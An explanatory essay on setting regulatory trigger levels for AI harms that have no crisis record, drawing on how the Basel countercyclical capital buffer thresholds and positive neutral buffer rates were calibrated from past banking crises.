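# Setting regulatory trigger levels for AI without past crises to learn from

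## What a trigger level is and what past crises contribute to setting one

A trigger level, or threshold, is the value of a measured quantity at which a rule requires or prompts a specified response. Regulators use trigger levels where harm builds up slowly and acting after the event would be too late. For example, banking supervisors can order banks to hold extra capital when lending outgrows the economy, and they chose the starting point by comparing the years before past banking crises with ordinary years. Laws on artificial intelligence and the safety policies of AI developers now contain trigger levels too, but for some of the harms people fear from AI, there are no past cases to compare.

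A trigger rule has four parts: an indicator, a level, a response and a lead time. The indicator is a quantity measured regularly because it is thought to move before the harm occurs. The level is the value at which the rule fires, the response is what must then happen, and the lead time is how long the response takes to protect anyone. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) define the signal as 1 if the indicator y exceeds the level k, and 0 otherwise. Calibration means choosing k and the size of the response, and giving reasons for both. They also ask that the indicator be hard for any single firm to manipulate, since the firms that would bear the cost of the response have a motive to keep the reading low.

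An indicator is useful only if its warning comes at the right time. Under the Basel rules, banks have a year to comply once a regulator raises the capital requirement. Data also arrive late, and officials usually watch a trend for a while before acting. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, conclude that a warning has to come at least one and a half to two years before the crisis. A warning can also come too early, because booms are popular and a regulator who restrains one more than about five years before any trouble will face political pressure to stop. The European Central Bank, in its *Financial Stability Review* (2013), criticised the original Basel evidence because the tests had ignored the twelve months that banks need to raise the capital, so an indicator could pass them and still give its warning too late.

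### Structural AI risk

Most discussion of AI risk concerns either misuse by a person or the malfunction of a system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes institutions, incentives and dependence. Their example is the European railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war, even though the trains ran as intended. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that the category's boundaries are vague if it includes every risk in which structural causes are especially important.

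The structural risk that matters most here is gradual disempowerment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and judgment step by step, with no sudden takeover. One mechanism it describes is a decline in training. Once people expect machines to take over a task, firms and individuals stop investing in the human skill, which makes it more likely that machines will replace people at that task.

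A hypothetical tax authority lets an AI system assess returns. The system is cheap and accurate, so the authority stops training assessors, and students who see no jobs ahead stop studying tax law. Fifteen years later, no staff member can check an assessment or run the office without the system, and parliament has to ask the supplier which changes to the tax code are feasible. No malfunction or misuse caused this crisis, and it did not happen on any particular date. The authority could easily have counted, every year, the assessors who could still work unaided. Deciding how few is too few is much harder, because no earlier tax authority has gone through the same decline and recorded its figures.

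Whether disempowerment would unfold this way is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms of two gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. A regulator setting a trigger for this harm would therefore be unsure how the harm would occur, as well as what level to set.

### What a crisis record does

A crisis record is a set of past events of the kind regulators want to prevent, together with the indicator's values before each one. Regulators can use it to separate old readings that came before a crisis from those that did not. Drehmann and colleagues assembled 49 banking crises in 36 countries. They had to pool countries because a single country has a crisis only once every 20 to 25 years on average. They counted a signal from the trigger as correct if a crisis followed within three years. A missed crisis is one that came without a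 signal, and a false alarm is a signal that no crisis followed.

Even this record needed judgment. Drehmann and colleagues took most crisis dates from published lists but decided some themselves, partly by writing to central banks. They also warn that some signals counted as false alarms were good warnings. A signal counts against the indicator if it comes four years before a crisis, which is outside the window, or if it comes before a period of severe strain that the authorities managed to defuse.

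With the readings sorted, a regulator can compare levels. A low level catches most crises and fires often in quiet times, while a high one does the reverse. The usual way to settle the matter is a loss function, a formula that turns both kinds of error into one number to be made as small as possible:

Loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of quiet periods with a false alarm)

The weight θ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much worse the regulator thinks it is to miss crises than to raise false alarms. The regulator has to choose θ by preference because it cannot be derived from data.

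In an invented example, an indicator has 25 yearly readings. Five came in years just before a crisis and were 3, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The other twenty came in quiet years and were mostly lower. The trigger fires when a reading is above the trigger level.

| Trigger level | Crises missed (of 5) | False alarms (of 20) | Loss, θ = 0.2 | Loss, θ = 0.5 | Loss, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0%) | 10 (50%) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
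| 5 | 1 (20%) | 4 (20%) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 2 (40%) | 2 (10%) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 4 (80%) | 1 (5%) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 5 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A regulator who weighs the two error rates equally picks level 5, where the loss is 0.20. One who mainly fears missing a crisis (θ = 0.8) picks level 2, and one who mainly fears false alarms (θ = 0.2) picks level 7. The regulator still has to make a value judgment, but can use the record of past crises to see what errors each level would have produced.

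With so few crises, a single one can change the chosen level. Removing the one crisis that followed a reading of 3 moves the regulator with θ = 0.8 from level 2 to level 5. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, show that this is a general weakness of levels fitted to past data. They generated random, unrelated events and indicators, then fitted a trigger. It appeared to beat ignoring the indicator by 0.03 on their scale with 100 observations and by 0.0018 with 10,000, although the true advantage was zero. Fitted levels also shift as new data come in, so a regulator may act in response to a change in the level rather than in the danger.

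### The same calculation without crises

If we remove the five crises from the example and keep the twenty quiet years, the share of crises missed becomes zero divided by zero, so neither it nor the loss function has a value. *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* (Sarlin, 2013) proposes a version that accounts for how rare crises are by counting both errors as shares of all observations. This version can still be calculated, but the number of missed crises is zero at every level, so the first term drops out and only false alarms remain. To minimise false alarms, a regulator would set the level above the highest reading on record. In the table that level is 15, which never fires.

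So a regulator who applied the standard procedure to a harm that has not yet happened would get either no answer or a rule that never triggers action, whether the real danger was negligible or enormous. Changing the formula does not help. Drehmann and colleagues preferred to minimise the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the share of crises caught, provided the indicator caught at least two thirds of crises. That share cannot be calculated if there have been no crises.

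One way of setting a level needs no fitting. Suppose the indicator is a probability of crisis, p, and the regulator assigns a loss of μ to a missed crisis and 1 − μ to a false alarm. The expected loss is then p × μ from staying silent and (1 − p) × (1 − μ) from acting. The two are equal when p = 1 − μ, so a regulator who puts the loss from a missed crisis at 0.8 and from a false alarm at 0.2 should act once the probability passes 20%. Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend this rule even where crisis data are plentiful. In their simulations it outperformed fitted levels on new data on average, though it did better in only slightly more than half of the runs and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The rule is attractive for a harm without precedent because the level depends only on the regulator's preferences. But the rule also needs an accurate probability, which in banking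 comes from a model estimated on past crises, and a harm without precedent has no past crises on which to estimate one.

### What a quiet record shows

Statisticians have a standard way to use a record with no crises to put an upper limit on the probability of one. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation, the "rule of three", to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They gave it for n above 30.

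Fifteen years without a crisis are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 20% by the shortcut, or 18% by the exact formula. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide public use only since late 2022, and even four full years without a crisis would leave the exact upper bound at 53%.

These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that multiplying several of them together compounds the pessimism. For AI, though, the bound may be too low, because the formula assumes that every year carries the same risk. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for fourteen years and jumps to 30% in the fifteenth, when a much more capable system comes into general use. There would still be about a 61% chance of no crisis in all fifteen years, even though the current risk is well above the 18% bound. The formula still limits the average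 risk over the years that have passed, but a regulator needs to know the risk in future years, when the systems will be different and people will depend on them more.

When harms are slow, a quiet year may not be a trial that society passed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. If that is right, the damage builds up during the quiet years. All fifteen years at the tax authority would have been recorded as uneventful.

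According to Drehmann and Juselius, a regulator whose indicator carries no information should either always act or never act. Always acting is better if regulation costs less than the probability of a crisis times the damage that regulation would prevent. Suppose regulation costs 1 unit a year and would halve the damage from a crisis, which is otherwise 50 units. Permanent regulation is then worthwhile if the yearly risk of a crisis is above 4%. Fifteen quiet years are consistent with a yearly risk anywhere from zero to 18%, so they don't settle the choice. It would take about 75 quiet years, at constant risk, to lower the upper bound to 4%.

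Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior opinion about the risk, does produce a single estimate, but with so little data the result depends on the prior. Two textbook priors meant to express ignorance give 5.9% and 3.1% after fifteen quiet years, one on each side of the 4% line. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends basing the prior on what people know about the risk.

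### What can stand in for the record

That recommendation amounts to an argument for expert judgment. Specialists estimate the probability of the harm from what they know of its causes, and a set procedure can score and combine their estimates. But nobody can check those estimates against the harm itself until it occurs.

A scenario specifies a bad course of events and is used to estimate how much damage those events would do. The estimate helps in setting the size of the response, but it does not include the chance that they will happen.

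Simulation comes closest to replacing the missing record of past crises. An analyst builds a model of the system, runs it many times to produce artificial histories, some of which include disasters, and counts the misses and false alarms at each candidate trigger level. Any errors in the model carry over into those counts.

A precautionary default is a version of the "act always" policy in which a protective setting applies from the start, until evidence justifies relaxing it. It needs no early warning, but somebody has to bear its burden even in years without a crisis and decide what evidence would be enough to relax it.

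## The countercyclical capital buffer: thresholds fitted to past banking crises

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up while credit is booming and may use once the regulator releases it. Capital is shareholders' money and retained profit, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The buffer normally runs from 0 to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans for more than safe ones. A bank with £100 billion of such assets would need up to £2.5 billion of extra capital.

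The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out how to operate the buffer. Supervisors from the main economies drew it up after the crisis of 2007–08. The buffer's stated aim is to leave banks strong enough to keep lending when a boom ends, and any restraint on the boom itself is a side benefit. The guide contains a formula that turns national credit figures into a suggested buffer. The Committee chose the trigger levels, 2 and 10, by checking what the formula would have suggested before past crises. A later proposal for regulating AI developers borrows the design.

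### From credit figures to a buffer

The regulator first divides all outstanding credit to households and non-financial firms by GDP. Credit should include bonds and loans from abroad, because banks can suffer in a bust even when others did the lending, but for many countries the Committee had data only on bank loans. The Committee excluded government debt because it tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, which would have made the signal less clear.

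A high ratio alone is no sign of danger, since credit tends to outgrow the economy for decades as a financial system develops. So the regulator subtracts a long-run trend, and the difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap. The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics for drawing a smooth line through uneven data. The filter finds the line that makes this sum as small as possible:

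Σ (ratio − trend)² + λ × Σ (change in the trend's slope)²

The first term grows as the line moves away from the data, and the second grows as the line bends. The smoothing parameter λ sets the penalty for bending. If λ were zero, the line would match the data exactly and the gap would always be zero, while a very large λ would make the line straight. Economists who study business cycles in quarterly data use 1,600. The Committee used 400,000, on the assumption that credit cycles last about four times as long. By a common rule, λ rises with the fourth power of the cycle's length, so a cycle four times as long gives 1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600.

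The filter is also one-sided, so the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter. A regulator in 1988 could not have known the credit figures for 1990, so a fair test of the rule for 1988 cannot use them either.

The last step converts the gap into a buffer. Below a lower threshold L the buffer is zero, above an upper threshold H it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and in between it rises in a straight line:

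Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − L) / (H − L), with L = 2 and H = 10

A credit-to-GDP gap of 6 percentage points is halfway between the lower and upper thresholds and gives a buffer of 1.25%. The calculated buffer is only a starting point, and a national authority may set a different one if it publicly explains its reasons.

### Britain before the 2007 crisis

The Basel Committee illustrated the formula with British figures. In the third quarter of 2004, credit was £1,488 billion and GDP was £1,187 billion, a ratio of 125.4%. The trend was 122.6%, so the gap was 2.8 percentage points, above 2 for the first time in that boom.

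| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Buffer under the formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
| 2005 Q4 | 131.9 | 127.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5 |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5 |

The warning came twelve quarters before the crisis, but nearly all of the buffer would have resulted from one year of very fast credit growth. If the authority had followed the formula, given banks the full year's notice and received its figures one quarter late, the buffer in force in the third quarter of 2007 would have been about 2.4%, based on the gap of 9.7 in the second quarter of 2006. If the crisis had broken out a year earlier, the buffer would have been only about 0.2%.

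The last row shows a different problem, because the gap was still rising in early 2009, when British banks were already deep in trouble and needed to use their capital. Credit had kept growing while GDP fell. A regulator who followed the formula would have kept the buffer at its maximum throughout. The Committee therefore advises authorities to release the buffer promptly in times of stress, based on other indicators, but gives no trigger level for doing so.

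### Why 2 and 10

L and H had to meet three criteria. L had to be low enough that the gap would pass it at least two to three years before a crisis, so that banks could raise capital gradually. It also had to be high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. H had to be low enough that the buffer would reach its maximum before major crises, such as those in Japan in the 1990s and the United States in 2007.

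To apply them, the Basel Committee tabulated the gap over the five years before 24 banking crises. It sorted the crises into very severe ones, other crises with domestic causes, and crises that came from banks' exposures abroad. The average gap in the last year before each crisis gives this count:

| Type of crisis | Episodes | Gap below 2 | Gap from 2 to 10 | Gap of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
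| Very severe | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Other domestic | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| From foreign exposures | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 5 | 4 | 15 |

In most cases, the gap was very high just before the crisis. The five below 2 were France in 1994, South Africa in 1989, Switzerland and Germany in 2007, and Japan in 2008. In France and South Africa, the gap had been higher a few years earlier. In the other three, it did not average above 2 in any of the five years, and Germany's gap in the final year was −11. German and Swiss banks lost money largely on lending to foreigners, notably Americans, which domestic credit figures do not include. Basel III partly deals with this by making each bank's buffer a weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends.

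The lead-time criterion is harder to meet. Three years before the crisis, the yearly average gap was above 2 in 18 of the 24 cases. It was above 2 in all nine very severe crises, the group on which the Committee based its choice of L.

Of these nine crises, the British one of 2007 had the most influence on both thresholds. Britain's average gap in the third year before the crisis was 2.86, the lowest of the nine, and the next lowest, the American one, was 7.72. Without Britain, setting the lower threshold at 7 would have given the other eight countries the same lead time, though it would have suited some of the milder crises less well. Britain also limited how high H could be, because its gap peaked at 10.86 before the crisis, the lowest peak of the nine. The criterion for H sets no minimum, so 6 would also have met it, and 10 was about the highest round number that did.

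The count of 24 crises also overstates the independent evidence for the rule, because nine of them began in 2007 or 2008 as part of one worldwide collapse. The result also depended on how the Committee sorted the crises by severity, which it says involved "a small degree of judgement". If it had classed Germany's crisis as very severe, no sensible level of L would have met the criterion.

Deciding what counted as a false alarm also took judgement. In the late 1990s the gap was high enough to trigger a buffer in Germany, but no crisis followed. The Committee responds that German banks came under severe strain soon afterwards. That is a fair point about Germany, but it would be less persuasive as a general practice, because a defender of any indicator could search for trouble after each false alarm.

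The guide adds that a more formal statistical exercise had confirmed 2 and 10, but it doesn't describe the exercise. Wezel (2019), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, remarks that the Committee never explained the derivation in much detail and that surprisingly few studies have questioned it. He cites one that did, by Detken and others in 2014, which put the best value of L between 1 and 3, depending on how the policymaker weighs missed crises against false alarms. The study also suggested that H could be somewhat higher than 10 for the European Union. India had by then proposed its own thresholds of 3 and 15.

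### What the statistical tests found

Drehmann and colleagues ran the fullest published test of the gap. They compared it with other measures of the economy, such as GDP growth and property prices, with banks' profits and losses, and with market prices such as the interest premium on risky bonds. They had usable data on the gap for 36 of their 49 crises. They ignored all signals in the two years after a crisis began, because an indicator need not predict a crisis that is already under way.

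They ranked the indicators by the false-alarm rate divided by the share of crises caught, known as the noise-to-signal ratio. An indicator that catches 80% of crises and gives a false alarm in 20% of quiet periods has a ratio of 25%, and a lower ratio is better. For the gap, they obtained these results:

| Trigger level (points) | Crises caught | Quiet periods with a false alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
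|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 4 | 83% | 29% | 35% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 8 | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| 12 | 53% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 13% |

No other indicator did as well over the full dataset. Bank profits and losses had ratios well above 70% when they caught at least two thirds of crises, and GDP growth, the obvious candidate, had a ratio of about 60%. GDP growth is a poor indicator because many credit booms outlast the ordinary business cycle, and many recessions happen without serious trouble at banks.

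The ratio keeps falling as the level rises, so choosing the level by the ratio alone would give a trigger that catches hardly any crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore set a floor, requiring the trigger to catch at least two thirds of crises. At a level of 10 the gap catches only slightly more than that, and one or two more misses would have ruled the level out. A floor of one half would have led to a level of 12, and a floor of three quarters to a level of 6. They took two thirds from earlier work as a good compromise and say that their main conclusions hold with the other floors. The gap's rank among the indicators does hold, but the best trigger level changes.

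With these figures, the loss function is smallest at a threshold of 10 if θ is 0.5 and at 2 if θ is 0.8. A regulator who mainly fears missing a crisis would therefore choose a threshold close to L, and one who fears both errors equally would choose one close to H. A buffer that starts small at 2 and reaches its full size at 10 is a reasonable compromise between them, and costs banks less than imposing the full requirement at 2. But banks must then hold some extra capital in more than a third of quiet periods, which fits poorly with the criterion that they should need none in normal times.

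Each trigger level also applies to only one way of measuring the gap. When Drehmann and colleagues drew the trend with the business-cycle value of the smoothing parameter λ, 1,600, the best level that met the two-thirds floor was 2.5 and the ratio was 30%. With a straight-line trend fitted to the latest fifteen years, the best level was 8. The choice of λ also depended partly on the crisis record, since the researchers tried several values and 400,000 predicted crises best. The crisis record therefore doesn't support using the levels 2 and 10 for another indicator, or even for another version of this one.

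The researchers found no good trigger for releasing the buffer. Each measure of the economy or of banks' results marked the start of fewer than two thirds of crises. The premium on risky corporate bonds passed two percentage points in three of the four episodes with data, but it gave so many false signals that its noise-to-signal ratio was above 100%. Even with a record of past crises, the researchers could not derive a usable threshold, because the market data that might have supplied one covered too few of those crises.

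### The dispute over the gap

In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) answered the main criticisms that other economists had made of the gap. Both had worked on the 2011 study, so they were defending a measure they already advocated, though they tested some of the criticisms on new data.

One complaint is that the trend is estimated only from past data, so its latest value can shift considerably when new data arrive. Edge and Meisenzahl, using US data, found revisions as large as the gap itself, by Wezel's account, and concluded that the gap was an unreliable guide. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that regulators never have future data, so the gap should be judged by whether it predicts crises as measured at the time. When they recalculated the gap with later data included, it did better only within the last year before a crisis, when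 it is too late to raise capital, and worse at the horizons that matter for the buffer.

This reply successfully defends the trigger, because an instrument with a steady bias can still give a useful warning if the regulator chose the trigger level using the same biased readings. The reply does not support the idea that the gap measures how much credit is excessive, and Drehmann and Tsatsaronis concede that the indicator is not based on a formal model. The case for the indicator therefore depends heavily on its record of rising before crises. Without that record, there would be little reason to think that 10 points above a statistical trend was dangerous and 1 point was not.

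Countries with short credit series face a different problem, because the trend depends on where the data begin. To measure the effect, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis generated 100 artificial credit histories of 400 quarters each and calculated every gap twice, the second time leaving out the first five years. After ten years the two calculations typically differed by less than half a point, but in a sizeable minority of the histories the difference reached 4 points, half the distance from L to H. In most cases the buffer was unaffected after ten years, since many gaps lie below 2 or above 10 on either calculation. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis keep to the existing rule of thumb that a country should have at least ten years of data before it uses the gap.

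Ten years of data may not be enough if the series contains a jump. When Japan's statisticians changed how they compiled credit figures in 1998, the credit-to-GDP ratio moved by about 10 points, and a simulated break of that size took more than twenty years to disappear from the gap. In emerging economies, the gap still predicted crises better than chance, but only marginally when predicting more than three years ahead, and that result comes from at most ten crises. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017), in *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, studied 34 countries and found less support for the gap. It failed their test with limited data, and they warn that the 10-point anchor can mislead where credit series are short.

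Gonzalez and colleagues also found indicators based on credit growth that had lower noise-to-signal ratios than the gap. Other researchers have proposed using house prices, the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt, or banks' reliance on funding other than ordinary deposits. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis compared six indicators across 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. They scored each indicator across all possible trigger levels, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The gap scored best two to five years before a crisis, and debt-service costs scored best closer to the crisis. They accept that combinations of indicators can beat the gap, but argue for keeping it because most countries have the data and a single number is easier to explain to banks and the public.

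Hartwig, Meinerding and Schüler (2019) raise a more basic challenge in *Identifying Indicators of Systemic Risk*. Using data from the G7 economies, they first tested whether an indicator predicted financial disruption a set number of quarters ahead, then whether the predicted risk was associated with weaker economic growth, particularly in the worst 5% of outcomes. The gap often contained some information, but high values signalled danger in some countries and low values in others. The Basel rule works only if high values signal danger in every country.

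Part of this conflict arises because the two sides asked different questions. Drehmann and colleagues used a three-year window because they think the exact date of a crisis is unpredictable. Hartwig and colleagues object that such a test looks for the vulnerable years before a crisis, which researchers can identify only once they know when the crisis came. They found that low growth in credit and asset prices went with high risk, since the boom had usually turned before the crisis began. Because a buffer takes a year to build, a warning of a vulnerable period is more useful than a prediction of when the crisis will start, so this finding does not refute the Basel rule. But it weakens the assumption that one pair of thresholds suits every country.

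The last main criticism is that a buffer tied to the gap could make recessions worse. Repullo and Saurina pointed out that the gap tends to move against GDP growth, so the buffer could rise in a slump. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis examined 53 countries and found a negative but tiny correlation of −0.08. It vanished when they left out periods in which the gap was too low to trigger a buffer and the two years after each crisis, when the regulator should already have released the buffer. They add that the buffer is meant to protect banks from the financial cycle and that other policies should manage the business cycle.

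The figures are reassuring, but the second exclusion is justified only if regulators override the formula after a crisis. It leaves out readings such as Britain's gap of 23.8 in early 2009. One proposed fix is to divide credit by a five-year average of GDP, so that a sudden fall in output affects the gap less. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tried this and found that it could reduce false signals in recessions but made predictions somewhat worse overall.

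### The size of the buffer and the role of judgement

All these tests concern when the buffer should switch on, so they give much less support for its size. Wezel observes that the Committee fitted the thresholds to give a good signal and did not tie the buffer to any particular level of loss. A trigger fitted to crisis dates can indicate that trouble is likely, but those dates alone do not show whether banks will lose 1% or 5% of their assets.

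Wezel tried to supply the missing evidence using loan losses from European Union member states. He first estimated how much of each country's losses the fall in GDP could explain, then found that the credit gap before the crisis explained the remainder, though for the former communist countries a trend with much less smoothing fitted better. Consistent loss figures went back only to 2007, so his evidence on size comes from a single crisis.

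National authorities have used the freedom the guide gives them. The Bank of England adopted 18 core indicators, including the gap, and Switzerland and Norway added measures of their property markets. Some regulators have since gone further and set a default buffer above zero that applies even when no indicator signals a warning. The Basel Committee says the gap "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times", and it wants authorities to check the signal against asset prices, lending conditions and other evidence. A published number is still useful when regulators make the final decision by judgement, because a regulator who wants to ignore a gap of 12 has to explain why.

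If the buffer works, it will also weaken the evidence for its own trigger. Better-capitalised banks should survive credit booms that would once have ended in a crisis, and a high gap with no crisis after it will then count as a false alarm. Drehmann and colleagues foresaw this and argued that the loss of predictive power would be no reason to abandon the scheme. They are right, but a later regulator will be unable to tell from the gap's record alone whether the buffer prevented a crisis or none was coming.

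## The positive neutral buffer: a default rate that needs no warning signal

When the Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe in early 2020, regulators had very little countercyclical buffer to release. At the end of 2019 it averaged only 0.3% of risk-weighted assets across the European Union, compared with 4.0% for all capital buffers combined. Relief measures in the euro area then freed about €140 billion of bank capital, including about €12 billion from releasing the countercyclical buffer. These figures appear in *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a survey of 30 countries by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system.

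The buffer was small even though regulators had a formula based on past crises. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, point out that many countries had a negative credit-to-GDP gap from 2015 to 2019, for which the Basel formula gives a buffer of zero. The Basel Committee chose the formula's thresholds to warn of crises that follow credit booms, but a pandemic can start at any point in the credit cycle.

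Many regulators have since adopted a positive neutral rate, a buffer above zero that applies even when they judge risks to be neither subdued nor elevated. Britain was the first to do so, in 2016. By November 2024 at least 17 jurisdictions had such a rate or were introducing one, according to the Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024).

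### How the default works

Suppose a country has a neutral rate of 1%. After a crisis, the regulator leaves the buffer at zero while banks recover. Once the economy is growing and banks are profitable again, it raises the buffer to 1%, even with no sign of a credit boom. If credit and property prices then surge, it raises the buffer further, towards 2.5%. If a shock hits at any stage, it can cut the buffer to zero immediately. In most European countries with a neutral rate, the buffer at the top of a boom is no higher than it would have been without a neutral rate, but banks build part of it earlier, so they hold more capital on average over the cycle.

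A regulator relaxes the positive neutral buffer when the danger arrives and banks need the capital, whereas it usually relaxes a precautionary default once evidence shows that the danger is small. The official release matters because banks hesitate to use a buffer that is still in force. A bank may cut lending instead, because falling below the requirement could limit its dividends and make it look weak to investors.

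A default buffer rate removes the need for a warning, but regulators still have to decide when to build the buffer and when to release it. Fifteen countries told the ECB/ESRB that favourable conditions at banks were among their main criteria for starting to build it. Of the eleven that answered a question about numerical thresholds, only five had set any. Most countries look for loan losses or a sharp tightening of credit before they cut the buffer below the neutral rate. The Basel Committee found that authorities generally avoid fixing the conditions in detail beforehand.

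### Who has adopted it, and why

The two surveys together list 21 jurisdictions that have a default buffer rate or plan to adopt one. The table shows their status in January 2025, and any later dates are what the authorities planned at that time.

| Neutral rate | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom, Iceland (as a minimum), Poland (planned for September 2026) |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
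| 1% | Australia, Cyprus (minimum 0.5%), Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Lithuania, Slovenia; planned for mid-2025: Hungary, Latvia; proposed for January 2026: South Africa; planned for October 2026: Spain |
| 0.75% | Portugal (planned for January 2026) |
| 0.5% | Greece (planned for October 2026) |
| No fixed target | Denmark, Norway |

The main reason, given by 17 of the 30 European countries, is doubt that regulators can spot danger in time. Data arrive late, and the established indicators may not capture a new kind of risk. Lithuania adopted its neutral rate in 2017 partly because the credit-to-GDP gap and other credit indicators gave conflicting signals. Fifteen countries also wanted protection against shocks unrelated to domestic credit, such as wars and natural disasters. The Bank of England has released its buffer after two such shocks, the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU and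 the pandemic.

A default rate also helps when the credit gap gives no warning of a banking crisis, as in Germany and Switzerland in 2007. A neutral rate of 1% would have given banks there at least some extra capital. The drawback is that banks must also hold that capital through many quiet years, which has the same effect as a small, permanent false alarm.

### Choosing the rate

Regulators can calibrate the neutral rate in two main ways. In an indirect calibration, the regulator works out the buffer that banks would need when risks are high and then sets the neutral rate at some share of it. The share depends on how much risk policymakers will accept, so it is a value judgement much like the choice of θ in the loss function. In a direct calibration, the regulator sets the neutral rate without working out the high-risk buffer, for example by estimating what banks would lose in an ordinary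 downturn.

Most authorities combine several techniques. Ireland, Lithuania and Portugal ran stress tests with fairly mild scenarios, because severe scenarios are better suited to the peak of a boom. Slovenia's central bank found that a 1% rate would cover the average loss across its simulated scenarios. The Czech central bank treated the historical median of its financial cycle index as normal, which implied a rate of about 1%. It then estimated what a benchmark recession would cost banks on new loans if credit grew at a sustainable pace, which also gave 1%.

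The ECB has been developing two further methods. One uses the returns of 318 euro-area banks from 2005 to 2019 and sizes the buffer to cover losses that the credit cycle, the wider economy and the banks' own characteristics do not explain. A rate of 1% would have covered these losses in roughly three quarters of outcomes, and 1.5% in 90%. The other method simulates the same shocks at different levels of financial risk. If the fall in GDP at high risk justifies a buffer of 2.5%, the smaller fall at median risk justifies about 1.3%. But the model takes the 2.5% from the existing rules, so it cannot be used to check whether that maximum is right.

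Spain, South Africa, Ireland and Slovenia also used structural models to compare the cost of extra capital with its benefit in a recession. These models simulate how households, firms and banks respond to each other. Authorities usually set the final figure using expert judgement. The Basel Committee lists no quantitative technique for Sweden, Greece and Hong Kong, only judgement or a target for how much capital the authority wants to be able to release.

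The Dutch central bank based its 2% neutral rate mainly on past losses. It measured them by peak accumulated losses, the largest total loss that a bank ran up over any continuous period. If a bank's results in five successive quarters are −3, −2, +1, −4 and +5, the worst period is the first four quarters, with a loss of 8. For Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, the total was €12 billion, which happens to match the amount that the euro area released in 2020. The central bank set the rate in proportion to these losses. It also drew on its experience of cutting other buffers in March 2020, and wanted a rate high enough to let it release part of the buffer and keep the rest in reserve.

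The Bank of England used stress tests, historical losses and academic research to set its neutral rate. It announced a rate of 1% in 2016 and raised it to 2% in 2019, lowering other requirements to offset the increase. Its analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5–5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The Basel formula has a maximum of 2.5%. If the Bank had missed the boom and left the buffer at 2%, banks would have had between 40% and 57% of what they needed. This does not prove that the neutral rate is too low, because the Bank intends to go above 2% when risks are high.

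The neutral rate therefore removes the need for a signal about when to raise the buffer, but regulators still base its size largely on past losses. Those losses come mostly from financial crises, which is awkward for a buffer meant partly for new kinds of shock. The pandemic added little to the record. In Denmark, for example, the large loan losses that the authorities had feared did not occur. A regulator facing a harm with no recorded losses could also use a default, but would need another basis for its size.

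### What drives European buffer decisions

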